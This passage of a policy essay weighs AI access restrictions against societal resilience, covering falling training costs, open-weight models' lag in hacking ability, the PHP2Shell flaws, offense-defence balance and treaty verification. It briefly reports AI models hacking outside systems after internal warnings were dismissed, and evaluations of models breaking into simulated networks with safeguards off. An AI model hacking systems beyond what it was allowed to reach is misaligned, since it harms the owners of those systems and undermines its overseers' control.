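| 2 | $2.8 million | 960 |
| 3 | $460,000 | 160 |
| 4 | $77,000 | 27 |

Cheaper chips would speed this up. If the price of computation halved over the first two years, the cost would then be $1.4 million instead of $2.8 million.

The chip column illustrates Toner's point about invasiveness. Inspectors could hardly overlook a site with 35,000 chips, which fills a large building and uses a great deal of electricity. Four years later, four servers would provide the same ability, so inspectors would have to suspect a university basement as much as a giant data centre. To keep blocking that ability, a legal limit on training would have to tighten just as fast, from 10^26 operations in the first year to about 5 × 10^23 after three years.

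The rate is uncertain. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the run would still cost $11 million after two years, but if it improved tenfold a year, the run would cost $1 million. The sixfold figure is an average for general ability, so the cost of training a model skilled in biology or hacking could fall faster or more slowly. Actual models do show efficiency improving, whatever the exact rate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, scores higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and DeepSeek trained it with less than a sixth as many operations.

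Someone has to discover the better methods, and others have to learn them, before the savings spread. This is the best reason to protect research as well as weights. If the leading companies kept their methods secret, outsiders' costs would fall more slowly than the table suggests. But several Chinese companies do strong research and publish much of it, so secrecy in the United States would slow the fall without stopping it.

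Adding a dangerous ability to an existing model may not require a large new training run. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, attributes all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. The new version did more than twice as well on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough skill and chips could have tried something similar. A rule that covers only the training of new models from scratch would not have applied to this further training.

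### How far behind open models are

Most attackers will never train a model themselves, so the more immediate question is when someone will publish one that is good enough for an attack. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. In October 2025 it measured how far open models had lagged behind the frontier in reaching each level of ability since January 2023. The average lag was about three months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI did a second analysis. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model available and counted the days since the closed frontier had last been no better, allowing for statistical error. The average lag was four months.

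AISI ran its own tests of hacking ability for a July 2026 analysis. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

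Later figures are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of hacking ability. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found a delay of about 5.7 months on hacking tasks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

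Part of the spread comes from measuring different abilities. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of building attacks that exploit such flaws, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Someone who used only the first test would conclude there was no delay. Open models lag further on long simulated attacks, perhaps because these require a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps. AISI is less confident in this larger lag because it has fewer such tests.

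The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's May figure counts a statistical tie as a match, and would rise from four months to six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Estimates also use different end dates. AISI compared release dates, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the six to seven months were counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, so perhaps two of those months passed after the model appeared. Epoch AI's two figures for general ability use different methods, so the change from three months to four is poor evidence that the gap widened.

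All of these comparisons may understate the delay. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The choice of benchmarks can also distort comparisons over long periods. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set cannot fairly rank models from different years. The hacking figures do not measure how long a dangerous biological capability would stay limited to closed models.

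AISI's figure for hacking held up even after unusually large advances in closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. In July, AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would match them. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

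AISI reported the next such advance in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-defended company.

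If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, one could match GPT-6 Astra between February and May 2027, counting from October, when Astra was already near the top of Epoch AI's index. Counting from the December report gives April to July. These dates are extrapolated from a few models, and a large advance could take longer to copy. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete the hardest network. Even July would leave little time to negotiate a treaty, let alone build the inspection system it would need.

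### What still keeps the number low

Training a frontier model from scratch is still out of reach for almost everyone. Efficiency gains make existing abilities cheaper to reproduce, but leading developers use the same gains, along with more chips, to build more capable models. A newcomer who wants to compete at the frontier must therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars, plus the cost of a team with the expertise to train such a model.

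The shortage of chips also limits China's developers. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

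The Chinese site has about 7% of the larger site's capacity. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, in about eighteen months it could train a model that requires the whole larger site today, and train it just as quickly. The measured delay is much shorter, perhaps partly because American companies split their chips among many projects and customers, and partly because Chinese companies have other ways to catch up.

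One of these is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. He also blamed smuggled chips and ways around the export rules. Amodei has a commercial interest in stopping these practices, but they would explain how a country with so few chips stays so close.

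Keeping a model unreleased makes distillation harder, because competitors cannot collect its answers. It also keeps public measurements from capturing how far ahead the leading companies are. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. The head start was useful, but an open model with comparable skills appeared about five months later. This case can't show how well secrecy works by itself, because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview.

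Z.ai also planned at first to let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company has since published the weights. A developer can delay wider access by withholding a model's weights, but only until it or a competitor with a similar model publishes.

### The dispute over open weights

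The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, which came close to the best American models, made open weights a political issue in Washington. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised safety concerns about open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

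On 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter led by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. It compared them to open-source software, which anyone can study and improve, and which now supports most of the internet and many American military systems. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and, despite its earlier concerns, OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

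Three days later Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists, since the restriction would be unlikely to cover them. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so rules on publication would not help.

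Amodei proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. He acknowledged that the tests would work only if China took part, and thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Mandatory testing is still a restriction if a model that fails cannot be published, but unlike a ban, it restricts models for what they can do rather than for being open or Chinese.

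Amodei's remaining disagreement with the letter was about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories thought it did, but he thought the opposite at least as likely, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

There is some evidence for both sides in hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, answers that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Lambert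 (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software flaws was revealed in October. He thought the strain on security teams might be a sign that the system was working, as more people helped fix flaws, but he expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time.

American law gives the government more power over chips than over published model weights. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict chip sales, generally do not cover software or technology that is freely available. In January 2025 the department introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. It exempted published weights, and in May it announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

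A law against publishing weights could also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts might treat weights differently, since people can't read ideas in billions of numbers as they can in source code. Even if courts upheld the law, it would bind American developers, and most of the capable open-weight models come from China. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly do not cover open models.

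### Whom governments can keep out, and for how long

Governments can probably keep the number of frontier developers small for years. Each new generation of models needs a great many chips, and few companies can make those chips. Chip controls can slow China's developers but have not excluded them, and China is building its own supply. The realistic result is a frontier shared by a few companies in two countries. That helps with racing and loss of control, where the most capable systems matter most. It gives only temporary protection against a terrorist who needs a fixed level of capability.

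How long governments can keep people from running and modifying a dangerous model depends mostly on whether anyone publishes one. If someone does, recent experience with hacking suggests a delay of four to seven months after the capability first appears. Otherwise, an outsider has to train or steal a model. If the cost of training falls sixfold each year, a capability that first cost $100 million would be affordable to a group with $1 million after about two and a half years, and to someone with $10,000 after about five. An agreement not to publish could therefore lengthen the delay from months to years.

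An agreement not to publish dangerous capabilities would need nearly every capable developer to take part. Suppose thirty developers reach a dangerous capability and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 79%. With five developers it is 23%, so slowing the growth in the number of capable developers is useful even though governments cannot stop it. An agreement also gets harder to keep as the cost of development falls, because more developers have to consent each year.

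People who can only use a model through a company's service are the easiest to control, because the company can ban them. Bans are useful as long as attackers can't download an equally capable model. Once they can, banning a determined attacker mainly causes them to switch to an open model, where the company can no longer see what they do.

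## Preparing society instead of restricting access

If attackers will eventually be able to download a dangerous model, society can use the time before then to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Advocates of restriction assume such preparation would not reduce the risk enough. Their assumption looks weakest for attacks on software, where defenders had some success in 2026, and strongest for engineered pathogens.

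### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer can begin before anyone has built a dangerous system. It starts when people can clearly forecast what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had already begun. If so, governments have had almost two years to prepare, much longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones at hacking.

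Keeping the newest models private lengthens the buffer by delaying its end, while better forecasts lengthen it by making it start earlier. Toner therefore welcomes "uplift trials", in which developers measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. A warning that comes six months earlier gives society as much extra time as a six-month delay in publication, without restricting access.

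Toner suggests defending against hacking with a large programme to teach the operators of power grids and other vital systems about coming attacks and help them change their security practices. Governments could also encourage developers to build the newest models' defensive skills into widely used software before attackers get equally good models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To defend against pathogens, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring outbreaks more widely. She also favours drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can increase production quickly. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as a sketch.

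She would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval. Even one threat could do enormous damage if the buffer were too short for the operators of vital systems to overhaul their security.

Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control, because societies have long experience of criminals and terrorists getting more powerful tools but no experience of machines more capable than people. Someone could therefore reject restriction as a way to stop terrorists and still want it for the most capable systems.

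### From use to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions act on development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the later steps in three ways. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or more costly for the attacker, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

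Suppose a terrorist group uses a published model to attack a country's power grid. To avoid the attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders in grid operators' networks before they strike. To defend against it, operators could use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and warn each other about attacks they have seen. If the power still goes out, hospitals need backup generators, engineers need to have practised restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the losses.

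The effects of these measures multiply. If ten groups attack the grid each year, a fifth of them succeed, and each success cuts the power for ten days, the country loses twenty days of power a year. Halving the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the length of each blackout would reduce the loss to two and a half days, even though each measure alone would only halve it. This is less reassuring for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attack could do most of the damage before any remedy arrives.

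Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly assess risks, identify possible responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. This cycle can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies release their most advanced systems in stages, and they present adaptation as a complement to restriction.

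### Resilience first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). They argue that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, and that policymakers should reject nonproliferation and make resilience their main strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour preparing society over restricting access partly because a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then write a persuasive email, as a marketing department might. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect the employee whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that nonproliferation would leave society relying on a few models. A flaw in one of them could affect every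 product built on it, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation could also fail after a single leak of model weights.

Their other main reason is liberty. They hold that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. The state can pay for better defences without limiting anyone's freedom.

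Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some policies whatever AI turns out to be, including protecting the free press, training government staff, setting up early-warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. They also favour competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would therefore pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course, which is possible with regulators but not with a model whose weights are already public.

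In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary state action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it responds to expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. This sliding scale makes their position less absolute than it was in 2025. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, but they object to licensing regimes that let a government decide which models anyone may publish.

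Opponents of restricting access argue that the restrictions would keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the advantage that bombs need enriched uranium. If AI restrictions provide only a few months' delay, a government that wants more time will have to extend them to open models, paid access and perhaps the movement of researchers. People could then demand the same restrictions for the next powerful technology.

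Governments have misjudged such dangers before. American officials once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations loosened the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. This history supports caution about sweeping controls, but encryption mainly protects people, and nobody could have used it to kill millions.

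A closer precedent is automated software for finding security flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they have mostly been used for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were painful, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

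Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many local organisations to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They accept that the US government is bad at policies that need so many people to act. This weakens their case, because restriction has to be compared with the defences that governments will actually build. They answer that relying on restriction while neglecting defence would make the eventual failure worse.

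### Defences that nobody has to control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower people. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technology while favouring inventions that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

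Bostrom's differential technological development also puts protective inventions first, but those inventions could include a worldwide surveillance system. Buterin wants defences that don't depend on a powerful central operator. An air filter in a school, for example, removes both natural and engineered viruses without giving anyone power over the pupils. Cameras used to find people making viruses could also protect the pupils, but whoever ran them could use them against the public.

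It is not always clear which inventions are defensive. Buterin is wary of military technology because a weapon built to help one country resist an invasion may be used to attack in the next war. He also accepts that attackers may have the advantage in some fields, and does not consider this a failure in itself. That is reasonable if defences elsewhere can contain the damage, but an advantage in even one field could be disastrous if a single attack there could kill a large part of humanity.

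### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to turn two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, into working attacks. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

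Many people expected disaster. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes organisations around the world scrambling to respond. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Japanese banks had gone offline. By then the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes.

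Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, found that most published attack programs worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 break-ins recorded by a researcher at Perplexity, who had deliberately made the servers easy targets. There was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

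The episode is good evidence that defenders can use an adaptation buffer well. The defenders in this case learned of the danger months before the public did and protected the largest targets first. Secrecy helped, so the episode also supports a short, narrow restriction on dangerous information while defenders prepare.

Luck helped too, since the flaws were hard to exploit. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits built an attack program, which its chief executive said worked against standard configurations, but kept it private. A less responsible team might have sold it. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, and *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a further flaw reopened the same route of attack in November. Whittaker adds that the PHP Foundation gets a growing number of bug reports while its number of contributors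 stays about the same.

### Finding flaws and ruling them out

Equal access to better tools can first help attackers and later help defenders. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use a flaw only if it finds one that the defender missed, which has probability q(1 − q) for each flaw. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

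1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

Giving defenders better tools first makes the middle of this transition much safer. If attackers find half of the flaws and defenders find 90%, the chance of a break-in falls from 94% to 40%. The model overestimates defenders' success because it assumes that everyone installs fixes immediately, which is clearly untrue of PHP users.

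Formal verification can remove some flaws without finding them one at a time. Programmers write a mathematical proof that the software has a certain property, and a computer checks the proof. Writing these proofs by hand takes experts a long time, but AI that writes them could make the method practical for much more software.

A proof covers only what it states. For instance, it might show that no input up to a certain size can crash a program with a memory error. An attacker could still steal an employee's password or attack software outside the proof, but could not find an input of that size that causes such a crash, however good the attacker's AI. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, they will be a serious counterexample to the claim that attack always becomes easier more quickly than defence does.

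### Why biology is harder

Success in defending software is very weak evidence that society could withstand an engineered pandemic. Software companies can copy a fix to millions of machines in a day, while vaccines take far longer to reach people, and no proof can guarantee that a human body will resist infection. Defenders can also attack a copy of their own software thousands of times to see what breaks, but nobody can release a pathogen in a city to test the response.

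Biological attackers need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI so that officials can find gaps in the safeguards. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

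Controlling laboratory supplies instead of AI models is still a restriction, and it too needs international cooperation. If 99 DNA suppliers screen their orders and one does not, a careful attacker will buy from the one that does not. But far more people have reason to use a capable AI model than to order parts of a dangerous virus, so controlling the supplies inconveniences fewer people. Whether this would keep the risk low enough depends on how much AI comes to simplify the remaining physical work.

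### If attack stays cheaper than defence

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post by a writer who works on limiting the spread of AI, argues that preparation cannot be enough. Advanced AI may let people design many kinds of weapon, and society has to defend against all of them, while an attacker needs only the one with the weakest defence. A country with an excellent missile shield, for example, could still lose its capital to a bomb in a shipping container. According to the post, the cost of defence will probably grow exponentially with the number of threats and actors, while the cost of attack will grow only in proportion to them. A society prepared for one pandemic could face two pathogens released at once.

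Defending against one threat might only push attackers toward another that is harder to stop. If sewage monitoring, screening of DNA orders and identity checks made ordinary bioweapons unworkable, an attacker might turn to mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones. Mirror life could make outbreak monitoring and antibiotics largely useless. Attackers might next turn to swarms of insect-sized weapons, or to something nobody has yet imagined.

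If twenty groups a year attempted an attack that would kill a million people, defences that stopped 99% of them would still let one through every five years on average. Publishing a model's weights also removes the chance to learn from the first disaster, because the developer can never withdraw them. A government that delays publication unnecessarily loses some benefits for a year or two, but it can then allow publication.

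Societies are far richer than terrorists, so attackers do not necessarily win just because attack is cheaper than defence. If one group can spend $1 million and a society can spend $100 billion, the society can afford defences that cost 100,000 times as much as the attack. Against a thousand such groups, it could still spend 100 times as much as all of them combined. The claim of exponential costs also lacks a derivation, and some defences, such as clean indoor air and good masks, would help against many airborne pathogens at once. However, money cannot buy a defence that nobody knows how to build, and mirror life might be a threat with no known defence.

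One commenter on the post welcomes cheap weapons, arguing that ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight and will lose it if only governments can threaten anyone. The commenter adds that no terrorist cell could defeat an army, because bioweapons are slow and drones can stop other drones. This argument does not apply to attackers who want mass death, since they would not need to defeat an army.

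The most important reply is that ordinary restrictions would not solve the problem either. If the means of attack keep getting cheaper, delaying access by a few months or years only postpones the catastrophes. The post accepts this and suggests that the American and Chinese governments might monopolise the most advanced AI before it spreads, then keep everyone else from building it. If attack really has a permanent and overwhelming advantage, the argument supports a lasting monopoly on force much more than it supports export controls or delayed releases.

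### Measuring who has the advantage

Historical death rates are a poor guide to whether attack or defence has the advantage. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that theorists expect wars to be more frequent when attack is easier, but longer when defence is easier, as in the First World War. Either could produce more deaths. Territorial change may be a better measure for armies, but it is useless for cyberattacks or pathogens.

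Testing what a model can do for an attacker is not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to measure the balance between attack and defence separately in each field. A direct measure would be how much more a defender must spend to keep expected damage constant when attackers spend another dollar. Preparation can work if society can still afford that amount as AI improves, but not if the amount rises without limit or if no amount of spending would keep damage constant.

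In software, researchers could compare how long after a flaw's discovery the first reliable attack appears with how long most vulnerable machines take to get the fix. They could also record who finds serious flaws first, and whether repeated AI audits of the same program find fewer each time. Counts of attempted attacks are much less informative. During the PHP scare, one Dutch laboratory's decoy systems recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, yet reliable mass exploitation had not begun.

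In biology, researchers could send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and count how many get through screening. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work as well as with written plans. Health agencies could measure how soon they detect a simulated outbreak and how long they take to deliver masks and vaccines, then compare these times with how fast a plausible pathogen would spread. Developers and governments need the results before anyone publishes a model that might help someone make such a pathogen.

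## What international agreements would have to monitor and enforce

If defences would come too late, as they might against an engineered pathogen, the remaining option is to stop anyone from building or publishing a model that helps make one. A government can do that only on its own territory, so states would have to agree on limits and check that the others keep them, which diplomats call verification. Proposals range from unverified promises to a single international project that does all frontier development.

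| Mechanism | Who faces scrutiny | What inspectors see | What counts as a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Companies that sign | What each company shows its own auditor | A missed deadline or an ignored warning | Bad publicity |
| National law with outside testing | Developers in one country | Models, test results and sometimes the training process | Releasing an untested model, hiding an incident | Fines, a blocked release, prison |
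| Chip tracking and data-centre inspection | Owners of many AI chips | Serial numbers, locations, power use | Missing chips, an undeclared site | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions |
| Treaty limit on development | Anyone with enough chips to exceed it | All of that, plus what the chips are computing | A training run above the limit | Sanctions, perhaps force |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival states' leading projects | Whatever spies can find | A bid for a decisive lead | Cyberattacks, perhaps missiles |
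| Joint international project | Everyone outside the project | Everything inside it, and all large computing sites elsewhere | Any competing project | Closure, perhaps by force |

### Promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would conduct a separate assessment, and an independent board committee would receive all the reports. The accord creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, *Trump,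 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company now has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could hire one by 31 December, receive no report for years and still comply.

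Internal checks also depend on managers who listen to them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have heard those warnings, but under the accord no one outside the company could have forced it to act on them.

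The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. About 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and China, so the six governments that signed could inspect only a small part of the world's hardware.

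Voluntary commitments can still make binding rules easier to adopt. Companies that have already hired auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring auditors is unworkable, and the accord's text includes the possibility that Congress might later turn the commitments into law.

### Laws, and outsiders inside the laboratory

A law can bind companies that would rather not sign an agreement, and it can penalize violations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. Detecting violations is harder than binding companies or setting penalties.

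*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive calling for slower progress, proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company. With much the same access as employees, they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Someone who works in the building may notice that a training run the company said it had paused is still going, which a yearly auditor could miss because the company can prepare for the visit.

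Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei's November outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would require them by law. It also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and government power to block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce that wait, inspectors would have to know which model the company's researchers and AI agents use each day, because a model can speed up research for months before its release. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

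A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing a Republican Congress.

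The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test a system for that before it exists, and testing it afterwards may be too late. Regulators would need something they can measure before training starts, and the usual choice is compute.

A strict American law without a matching Chinese one might slow the most capable developers while doing nothing about Chinese open weights.

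### Counting chips

Compute is suited to inspection because chips are physical and very few companies can make advanced ones. ASML, a Dutch company, has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that inspectors check data centres against their declared inventories. Inspectors could start from the manufacturers' sales records and use electricity records to help find undeclared sites.

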